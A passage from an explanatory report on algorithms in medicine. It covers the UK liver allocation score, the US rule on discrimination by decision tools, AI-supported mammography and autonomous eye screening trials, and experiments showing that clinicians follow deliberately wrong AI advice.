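Technical settings caused some of the score's other effects. The service built the models in 2014 and used them without new estimates until October 2022. In a 2020 paper, NHS Blood and Transplant recorded concern over how many offers were going to patients with liver cancer. When statisticians tried to update the formula, they got unexpected results, which NHS Blood and Transplant traced to the choice of registration year for the baseline, the group of past patients against whom the model compares everyone else. In May 2023 the service set the weight on being a hospital inpatient to zero, although it was statistically significant in the models. For eight days in September 2019, an untested software change altered which patients appeared as candidates for named offers.

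*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) called for a formula that patients and clinicians could easily understand. A formal review in 2025 accepted much of the criticism. According to *NLOS*, PSC Support's response to a draft of the review, the review recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable and move to a score based on need, including quality of life. It also proposed an appeals process and a tool for calculating a patient's score. PSC Support welcomed these proposals but complained that changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years.

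Manas, the service's medical director for transplantation, announced in the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026 that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe appears to be the same person who co-wrote the 2023 criticism. The redesigned score was not yet in use, so patients who joined the list at the start of 2026 were still ranked by the formula due to be replaced under the review.

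Choosing cost as the target was an ethical decision, but the American developer presented it as a technical one. Patients had no stated principle to object to, and hospitals could easily mistake the score for a measure of need. The British service announced its principle and published results, which gave outsiders something to test. But many of the ethical choices were in the five-year horizon and in weights that few patients could follow, just as a classification threshold can contain an unstated judgement about which error is worse. Openness helped critics find the problem, but it did little for a patient who was waiting for a correction and had no way to appeal.

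### Whether doctors chose more fairly

The obvious alternative is for doctors to choose patients case by case, as British centres did before 2018. Waiting times were more equal across ages under the old system, though younger patients waited longer even then. That system did worse on deaths while waiting than the scheme did in its first two years. Which system was fairer therefore depends partly on whether the aim is to equalise waiting or to prevent deaths.

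Doctors can take account of suffering that the formula leaves out. Transplant centres still allocate some livers themselves, and PSC Support calls these a "lifeline" for some of its patients because clinicians can use them to help people whom the national score disadvantages. The group wants to keep this arrangement until a new scheme has proved fair. Its account is good evidence that discretion can correct a score's mistakes, although its members benefit from that discretion.

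Discretion also varies from place to place. The Organ Utilisation Group's *Honouring the gift of donation* found that British transplant centres differed significantly in the organs they were willing to accept. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Utilisation Group* links differences in local practice and resources to unequal access by region, social background and ethnicity. These findings show that a system which relies on local judgement can produce unequal results without any formula. Because they cover more than the choice between two patients on a list, they can't establish that doctors chose unfairly at the bedside.

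In the American case, clinicians had some say over who joined the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues found that their decisions corrected only a small part of the score's bias, and that a better prediction target would have corrected much more. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can notice that a patient is sicker than the score indicates, but can hardly see that the score is making the same error for thousands of others.

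Clinicians still exercise some judgement under the liver score, because a surgical team can decline an offer. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, 69 patients received 11 or more offers in the scheme's first seven and a half years, and one received 34. When considering an offer, the team judges whether the liver suits the named patient, not whether another patient needs it more. The score has replaced clinicians' judgement in comparing patients, and the dispute about age is about that comparison.

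### The American rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services added a provision on "patient care decision support tools" (45 CFR 92.210), which covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that this includes triage flowcharts and tools that determine eligibility for care, so calling a product a simple formula doesn't exempt it.

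The provision, as published in the eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), has three parts:

- Hospitals, insurers and others that the law covers must not discriminate through their use of these tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use.

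The duty to search covers a tool's inputs but not its target. A formula like the British liver score would be easy to identify because age is an input. The cost score did not use race, so a hospital that searched only for racial inputs would have found nothing. But the score did use age and sex, which should have led a careful hospital to examine it, and the duty to reduce risk is not limited to the characteristic that prompted the search. The general ban would apply whatever the inputs, but someone would still have to compare the health of patients with equal scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The provision does not explicitly require that test.

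The duties to search and to reduce risk took effect on 1 May 2025 and were still in force as of the eCFR's 16 July 2026 update. Enforcement is less certain. As the 2025 deadline approached, the American College of Radiology pointed to changed policy priorities, the removal of several online compliance resources and a major reorganisation of the department. The department's civil rights office can order an organisation that has discriminated to take remedial action, including for people whom the discrimination kept out of a programme. To complain, those people would have to learn that a score had kept them out, and the provision on decision tools doesn't require anyone to tell them.

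## Breast and eye screening with fewer or no human readers

Under the British liver score, a surgical team still assesses the patient before anyone operates, but in screening a specialist usually judges an image without meeting the person. Most images are normal and specialists are scarce, so health services have looked for ways to use fewer human readers. In a Swedish breast screening trial, software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. An American eye test for people with diabetes has no human reader. Both have stronger evidence than the sepsis alarms, though evidence for removing one of two readers doesn't apply to removing the only reader.

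### From two readers to one

According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram (a breast X-ray). In Germany the two work independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle the result. Each radiologist reads hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes programmes that are short of radiologists.

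The Swedish trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested whether most women could safely do without the second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that 105,934 women were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk level. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read examinations at low or intermediate risk and two read those at high risk. The software also pointed out suspicious findings, but no woman got a result from software alone.

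| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 15 | 15 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, which also reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If double reading takes two readings per examination, a cut of that size means nearly nine in ten examinations had only one reader. The false positive figures come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that, in that analysis, doctors recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group for further tests and 2.0% in the other group.

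### Cancers that appear between screenings

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening misses fewer, because nobody knows at the time of screening how many cancers are present. The number of interval cancers is a better indication. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Many are found because the woman notices a symptom. If the single reader had been overlooking dangerous cancers, the number of interval cancers should have risen, even if the software helped to find many others.

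The rates in the table did not rise measurably with AI support. They correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI support "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. This overstates the result, because a difference of 11 cases among more than 100,000 women could easily be chance.

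The trial established non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old by more than a margin set beforehand, in this case a 20% rise in interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval fell just inside that margin. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger or more advanced in the breast (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons only as description.

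Interval cancers are also an imprecise measure of missed cancers, because some left no trace on the earlier mammogram. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reviewed the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists found visible signs in 37 of them (31%) and nothing in the other 82, even with hindsight. If the same share held in Sweden, an 18% rise in all interval cancers, the pessimistic end of the trial's range, could mean that readers were missing over 50% more visible cancers. The trial's central estimate was a fall in interval cancers. Deciding whether a cancer was missed or invisible also takes judgement. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists reviewed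 429 interval cancers using a middle category of "minimal signs".

### Whether the extra cancers matter

The trial's most quoted result is its sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). Each additional cancer found at screening raises this figure, even one that would never have harmed the woman. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes her to treatment she didn't need.

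The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but only 0.2 fewer afterwards. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers at the start. Unless the remaining difference of 1.2 per 1,000 is due to chance, it consists of cancers that were found sooner or would never have caused symptoms. If the software brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the other group in later screening rounds, but if it found harmless cancers, its total will stay higher.

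The European panel argues that the extra cancers suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. This argument has some merit. Overdiagnosis is usually a worry with in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, and sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones. But a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused trouble can also be small and confined to the breast. Detection rates and interval cancers also do not measure deaths.

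### What the trial leaves open about software alone

The 80.5% figure describes radiologists and software working together, so it doesn't measure how the software would perform alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the program correctly classifies most cancers that screening detects but only about half of interval cancers.

MASAI also cannot separate the effect of the sorting from that of the detection support. The prompts may have helped radiologists find more cancers than were missed for lack of a second reader. MASAI did not test sorting alone, so its results may not apply to a programme that buys only the sorting. A radiologist reading alone may also look less carefully at an examination with a low score, a risk that other researchers have studied by giving radiologists deliberately wrong advice. MASAI's results already include any such effect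 in 2021 and 2022, but it could grow as radiologists get used to the software.

Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both radiologists and added software as a third reader. The radiologists did not see its output, and any examination it scored above a preset threshold went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This also outperformed conventional reading. A programme can therefore make screening more sensitive without removing a reader. The reason to remove one is to save labour, which is reasonable where radiologists are scarce. AJMC (2026) quotes Jessie Gommers, the lead author, as saying that the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

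The evidence is weaker for software used without a radiologist. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*, a summary of two studies of a Google model, describes a comparison in which the software was more sensitive than the first human reader, with statistically equivalent specificity. But the researchers used only three months of follow-up to establish who had cancer, compared with two years in MASAI, and that is too short to count most interval cancers.

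### An eye test with no human reader

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, and treatment works best early. Yet fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

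Their system, IDx-DR, moves the test into the primary care office. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One part of the software checks the quality of the photographs, and another looks for characteristic lesions, such as small haemorrhages, and combines the findings into a single result. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the result is either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and needs an eye specialist, or that the patient should be screened again in 12 months. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The product is now called LumineticsCore, and *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) notes that its manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it.

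The trial behind the decision enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices in 2017. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy.

| Output | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Rescreen in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

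Sensitivity was 87% and specificity about 90%. Roughly three in four referrals were correct, and about one in 23 patients with a negative result had the disease. The researchers recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, so the share of correct referrals would be somewhat lower in an ordinary clinic. IDx paid for the trial and Abràmoff led the company, but a separate contractor locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the end.

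The defence of this substitution is that the software answers a narrow question, was tested against a demanding reference standard and was held to performance limits set in advance, and that a specialist is available to see anyone it flags or cannot assess. MASAI's supporters can make much the same case for its substitution.

### The cost of a narrow question

Errors can be counted when the software answers a narrow question, and retinopathy is a good candidate because doctors agree on its signs and can treat it. But an eye specialist looks at the whole eye. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not refer six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of those six would have some form of glaucoma. Another 26 participants had deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration, and the software did not refer 13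 of them. Abràmoff and colleagues stress that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about other diseases.

The error count includes none of these cases because the software was not built to find them, though a clinician might have noticed them. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's summary of its decision, includes the required warning that patients should not rely on the test for any other disease and should see an eye care provider about glaucoma. Patients who believe they have just had their eyes checked may not make that visit.

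How much this matters depends on what care the patient would otherwise have had. Someone who would have had no examination loses nothing. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised completed eye screening among young people with diabetes to 100%, so the test can reach people whom specialists weren't reaching. A patient who already saw an ophthalmologist every year could be worse off switching to the software.

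### A demanding reference standard

Abràmoff and colleagues tested their own software against a demanding standard. Professional photographers took three-dimensional images that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's photographs, along with a scan of its thickness. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographers' images by majority vote. An almost identical version of the software had achieved 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study, where experts graded the same flat photographs that the software analysed. Sensitivity fell to 87% under the stricter standard, with novice operators in primary care offices. Accuracy claims from laboratory tests should be adjusted down by a similar amount until a field trial has been done.

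Earlier studies using a comparable standard had put the sensitivity of ophthalmologists examining eyes directly at 33%, 34% and 73%. The trial had no ophthalmologists examine the same patients, so the software can be compared with them only across different studies. The trial's expert readers also missed cases. The thickness scan showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 participants, and the readers had spotted it from photographs in only six. The software referred 16 of the 19.

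Later accuracy studies have used the same design. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three prospective studies of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Expert graders were again the reference, and many of the authors were again from the company.

This design has no equivalent of an interval cancer. A missed breast cancer eventually turns up in a hospital, where someone can trace it back to the mammogram, but a patient with a false negative eye test goes home for a year without a specialist having seen the photograph. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* makes the point in engineering terms, arguing that removing the clinician improves speed and access but sacrifices continual feedback. A clinic could cheaply restore some of that feedback by sending a specialist a sample of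 the photographs graded negative.

### Limits set in advance

The trial's adjusted estimates were 87.2% for sensitivity and 90.7% for specificity, above the performance thresholds of 85% and 82.5% given in the FDA summary. It is unusual, and to the developer's credit, that the criteria for failure were clear in advance.

The trial's formal test was only whether it could rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The higher thresholds of 85% and 82.5% were the performance the researchers expected when they planned the study. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial shows convincingly that the system's sensitivity is above 75%, but not that it is above 85%. In a worst-case analysis, which assumed that the software was wrong about all 40 participants without a reference grading, sensitivity was 80.7%.

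Abràmoff and colleagues write that their targets, including 85% sensitivity, reflected regulatory requirements and the number of people they expected to enrol. Neither reason shows that missing 15 cases in 100 is acceptable. One could argue that it is, because the software found all 16 participants with the most advanced form of retinopathy and everyone above the lowest grade that called for referral. The missed cases were therefore mostly early ones, which next year's test might catch because the disease will have progressed. If the disease has not progressed, repeating the test would probably not help. When researchers tested 24 people ten times each, the output was identical every time for 23 of them.

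MASAI's margin involved a similar judgement. It allowed up to 20% more interval cancers, at worst about one extra case for every 2,800 women screened, in return for the saving in radiologists' time. Some women would accept that and others wouldn't. At least the trial's protocol stated the number, which is not done for most classification thresholds.

The FDA also limited changes to the eye test by requiring the developer to specify in advance how large a software change would require a new submission. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that the developer ran at eight practices in 2023 when it moved to a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one photograph per eye and covers less of the retina.

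### Unreadable photographs and the way to a specialist

In the American trial, the software could not assess 33 of 852 participants (4%), and ten of the 33 had more than mild retinopathy. Under the FDA's conditions, a clinic must retest such patients or refer them immediately. If all ten see a specialist, the whole process catches 88% of cases. If none do, it catches 83%.

Getting the failure rate that low required drops to widen the pupils of nearly a quarter of participants. Of the 73 people without a complete result, nearly half had a cloudy lens or one that graders could not assess, compared with a tenth of the others, and 47% were Black, compared with 28%. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, which is hard to reconcile with those counts. The group includes people whose reference images were at fault, so the counts don't show that the software rejects Black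 patients' photographs more often, but researchers should check whether it does.

Google's eye-screening software had the same safeguard when it was tried in busier clinics in Thailand. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with over 90% accuracy. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were trying it.

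The software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its designers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid unreliable results from poor photographs, but the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid leave. Some nurses thought the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes, and they lost time retaking or editing them. Slow internet connections also delayed screening, and one nurse described getting through ten patients in the first two hours.

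A count of false negatives and false positives would have missed almost all of this. The software's cautious design sent people on journeys that a nurse or a remote specialist might have spared them. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team brought clinicians back into the process by having eye specialists review unreadable images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

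The nurses also saw benefits in the software, which they hoped would support their readings and help them improve. Most felt able to recognise an abnormal eye but not to say how severe the disease was, and several complained that doctors dismissed their readings. Beede and colleagues therefore found that the tool could strengthen nurses' judgement while taking over part of the doctors' judgement.

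A larger study in the Thai national programme screened patients from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening retinopathy among 7,651 patients. Regional specialists checked every image as a safety measure. Nearly a third of the patients (2,412) were referred for disease, poor eyesight or an unreadable image, which is a large number for a country with 200 retinal specialists.

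A referral helps only if the patient keeps the appointment and gets treatment. The American trial did not follow patients that far, and there is still much less evidence on what happens after a referral than on accuracy. The FDA requires a warning that it is "critical" to advise patients to get follow-up care, but this doesn't ensure that they get it. A clinic can't know whether its screening prevents blindness unless it knows how many of its flagged patients saw a specialist.

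### Who answers for a missed case

When no clinician looks at the photograph, it's unclear who is responsible for a miss. IDx settled this early by accepting liability for its software's performance. In the American Medical Association's (AMA) *4 essentials develop successful health care AI solution*, Abràmoff argues that a primary care doctor who uses the system is outsourcing the diagnosis and shouldn't be liable for it. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abràmoff, Tobey and Char go further and make the creator's liability part of the definition of autonomous AI. AMA policy also holds that developers of autonomous systems "must accept this liability" for system failure or misdiagnosis, according to Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*.

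This addresses the responsibility gap because it names who is responsible before harm occurs. It also gives the developer a financial reason to avoid misses. But *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the arrangement as contractual and exceptional, so it may not apply to the next autonomous system a clinic buys. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, point out that developers can also cap their total liability to a hospital, or have the hospital compensate them when its own staff are at fault. The two might then dispute who was at fault if, for example, the software accepted a blurred photograph. Saenz and colleagues, who include Abràmoff, expect real clarity to come only from lawsuits.

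They also expect courts to favour doctors who follow a rigorously validated system, and they think a doctor's main legal risk is ignoring a correct recommendation. This would protect doctors who follow the system but give them little reason to act on their doubts about it.

The developer is liable for the diagnosis, but under the FDA's conditions physicians review the result and advise the patient about a referral. If a clinic never passes on a correct positive result, the patient may still go blind even though the software worked. In June 2026 the AMA published a statement calling for "meaningful physician oversight" whenever AI helps with a clinical decision, which is in some tension with its position on LumineticsCore. Physicians can oversee who takes the test and what happens afterwards, but the system is designed so that none of them has to look at the photograph.

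## Doctors who are given wrong AI advice, and doctors who lose practice

The American Medical Association, in calling for physician oversight, assumes that physicians will notice when an AI output is wrong. Hospitals assume the same when they describe a system as advisory. Researchers have tested this assumption by inserting errors into AI advice and counting how often doctors reject them.

Wrong AI advice can mislead a clinician in two ways, both forms of automation bias. The clinician may accept an incorrect output, which psychologists call an error of commission, or overlook something because the system did not flag it, which they call an error of omission. Deskilling, the loss of ability through lack of practice, happens more slowly, but it also makes doctors worse at checking the system.

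### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The screen showed a suggested rating, presented as the output of an AI system. On 12 of 40 mammograms the researchers had deliberately made the suggestion wrong. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, give the share of ratings that were correct:

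| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists did better than less experienced ones but still gave a wrong rating more than half the time. When the suggestion was right, the two groups did almost equally well, so a hospital could not tell from those cases which of its radiologists would catch an error.

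Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists reading without AI. The 79.7% is inexperienced radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right, and their accuracy without AI is unknown. If it would have been 60%, right suggestions raised it by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40, so the 60-point gap in the table would overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. A wrong BI-RADS rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because neighbouring ratings can lead to the same follow-up.

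In a newer experiment on missed cancers, the median radiologist's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the software wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Some of these errors therefore happen before the radiologist has judged anything, so telling radiologists to think critically about the output won't help much with a part of the image they have barely looked at. The same risk applies to single readers in a programme like MASAI.

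Concern about misleading computer advice predates current AI. Roy and colleagues cite two studies of older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. In one, the marks raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from normal tissue and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. In the other, which covered a whole screening population, the AUC was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. Inaccurate marks can reduce a good reader's accuracy more than a weak reader's, so an average over all readers can hide the harm to the good readers' patients.

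### A trial with AI-trained physicians

Doctors may follow wrong AI advice because they haven't been taught how these systems fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had been taught this in a 20-hour course on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

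Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. Alongside their usual resources, they could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered through ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered. The other 22 saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group the answers came from scored them on the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

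Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

The loss was probably larger than 14 points on the vignettes where ChatGPT's advice contained errors. The score covers all six vignettes, but only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the average loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the average also includes physicians who never saw the flawed advice.

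The 20 hours of training did not reliably protect these physicians from wrong AI advice, even though they were free to ignore it. The training may still have helped, since no untrained group saw the same errors for comparison. The trial was also small, and its physicians had no patient to re-examine. A good system would be wrong in far fewer than half of all cases.

### Wrong advice from any source

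A sceptic could object that wrong information from any source would have this effect. A mistaken referral letter or a confident colleague's wrong diagnosis may also mislead a doctor. Qazi and colleagues compared wrong AI advice with right AI advice, so their result would be much the same even if physicians trusted software no more than they trust a textbook.

Two more control groups would settle the matter. One would diagnose the same vignettes without advice, which would separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of correct advice. The other would receive the same wrong advice, word for word, but attributed to a human specialist. If physicians followed the wrong advice equally often whether they thought it came from software or a specialist, the cause would be a general openness to suggestion. If they followed it more often when they thought it came from software, they would have automation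 bias in the strict sense.

An earlier experiment included something like the second group. According to Roy and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians significantly less accurate whichever label it had, which supports the objection.

Wrong AI advice can make clinicians' decisions worse than no advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians in nine American states on written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't meet the body's needs. On the questions that the AI model mostly got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time after seeing its predictions. Each decision was whether to give a particular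 treatment, so random guessing would also have been right half the time.

The objection is probably right about the psychology, but a patient whose doctor believed a wrong output is no better off just because the doctor would have believed a colleague too. A colleague's mistake also usually affects one patient, whereas one model can give the same wrong answer in hundreds of hospitals. The objection does change the remedy. Teaching doctors about the weaknesses of machines should help if they trust machines too much, but if any confident suggestion sways them, they need to form a view before they hear it.

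### Correct judgements that AI overturned

Most of these experiments cannot show whether a particular doctor would have been right without the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then judged the same images again two weeks later with an AI prediction on the screen. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so if a pathologist overestimates and sends a sample with too few, the test may miss a mutation that should have guided treatment.

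In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), an expert switched from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong side, matching a wrong prediction. In 29, a correct prediction led an expert to correct an earlier mistake. Earlier studies in other specialties found that 6% to 11% of consultations overturned a correct judgement.

Yet the AI brought the estimates closer to the truth overall. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both results are possible because the experts tended to choose a new estimate nearly halfway between their first one and the AI's. Suppose an expert's first estimate is 30%, the AI predicts 16% and the truth is 26%. A new estimate of 23% puts the sample on the wrong side of the line, but it would count as an improvement in a study that reported only the average error, because it is closer to the truth.

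The 7% could be too low or too high as an estimate of how often wrong AI advice misleads experts. Its denominator includes cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the risk when the AI is wrong must be higher. But some of the 7% may not be due to the AI, because an expert who estimates the same image twice may cross the 25% line without any advice. The second round always included AI, and a third round without it would have shown how often that happens.

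Rosbach and colleagues also gave the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. There were 19 overturned judgements both with and without the countdown, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth with it (28 percentage points against 19). Experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a clinician's confidence in an AI output they have reviewed is poor evidence that they reviewed it well.

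### When good advice outweighs bad

AI advice can still make doctors more accurate overall. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases with and without their AI model, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it, and the pathologists worked faster with it. The researchers were testing their own model, but the improvement is large and based on more than 5,000 paired readings.

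Experiments with planted errors and trials like this one measure different things. Let w be the share of cases in which the advice is wrong, g the accuracy that doctors gain from right advice and h the accuracy they lose to wrong advice. Advice helps on average when (1 − w) × g is greater than w × h, which rearranges to:

w < g / (g + h)

If right advice adds 10 points and wrong advice takes away 30, the AI helps as long as it is wrong in fewer than a quarter of cases. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of their vignettes. Such experiments measure the harm a wrong output does. Guo and colleagues measured the net effect at their model's own error rate and found it clearly positive.

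Even when an AI system improves diagnosis on average, some patients get a wrong diagnosis from a doctor who would have been right alone, while others get a right diagnosis only because of the AI. A hospital that adopts the system because of its average benefit has accepted that trade-off, but it can at least try to reduce the errors the AI causes.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested that systems could show how probable each output is, hospitals could teach staff how a system produces its outputs, and clinicians should feel accountable for their own decisions. Clinicians would still see wrong suggestions with these safeguards. A system that uses selective prediction instead hides any prediction that is likely to be wrong and leaves the decision to the clinician.

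Developers usually use simulation to test an AI that withholds its answer when it is not confident. They combine the AI's answers on cases where it is confident with clinicians' unaided answers on the rest. This assumes that clinicians who are told the AI has withheld its answer will behave like clinicians who never had an AI. The first section's formula for manual review, which applies when a person reviews cases in the middle range, needs a similar assumption. Jabbour and colleagues set out to test the simulation's assumption.

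Acute respiratory failure suited the study because it has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease), each with its own treatment, and a patient may have several at once. The AI could therefore give a prediction about pneumonia and withhold one about heart failure in the same patient. Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The screen showed all the predictions to 125 clinicians. For the other 134, it replaced the unreliable predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Before continuing, these clinicians had to confirm that the message implied nothing about the patient.

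For the questions with unreliable predictions, the results were:

| | Right decisions | Missed treatments | Unneeded treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

(The second column is the share of patients needing a treatment who did not get it, and the third is the share not needing it who did.)

Withholding the predictions recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. It returned unneeded treatments to their earlier level, but clinicians missed as many necessary treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the message as a sign that the condition was absent, or gave more thought to the causes that still had a prediction on the screen. They also note that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment in this condition. By the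 earlier rule for choosing a threshold, a remedy that reduces false alarms but adds missed cases can do more harm than the original problem.

The drop in accuracy from 62% without AI to 55% with it was not statistically significant, though the rise in missed treatments was. All clinicians did the cases without AI first, so fatigue may have contributed. The extra misses occurred mainly among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool. Their miss rate rose by 13 percentage points, compared with 2 points among those who had used one. This suggests that people can learn what the message means, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was not designed to compare such subgroups.

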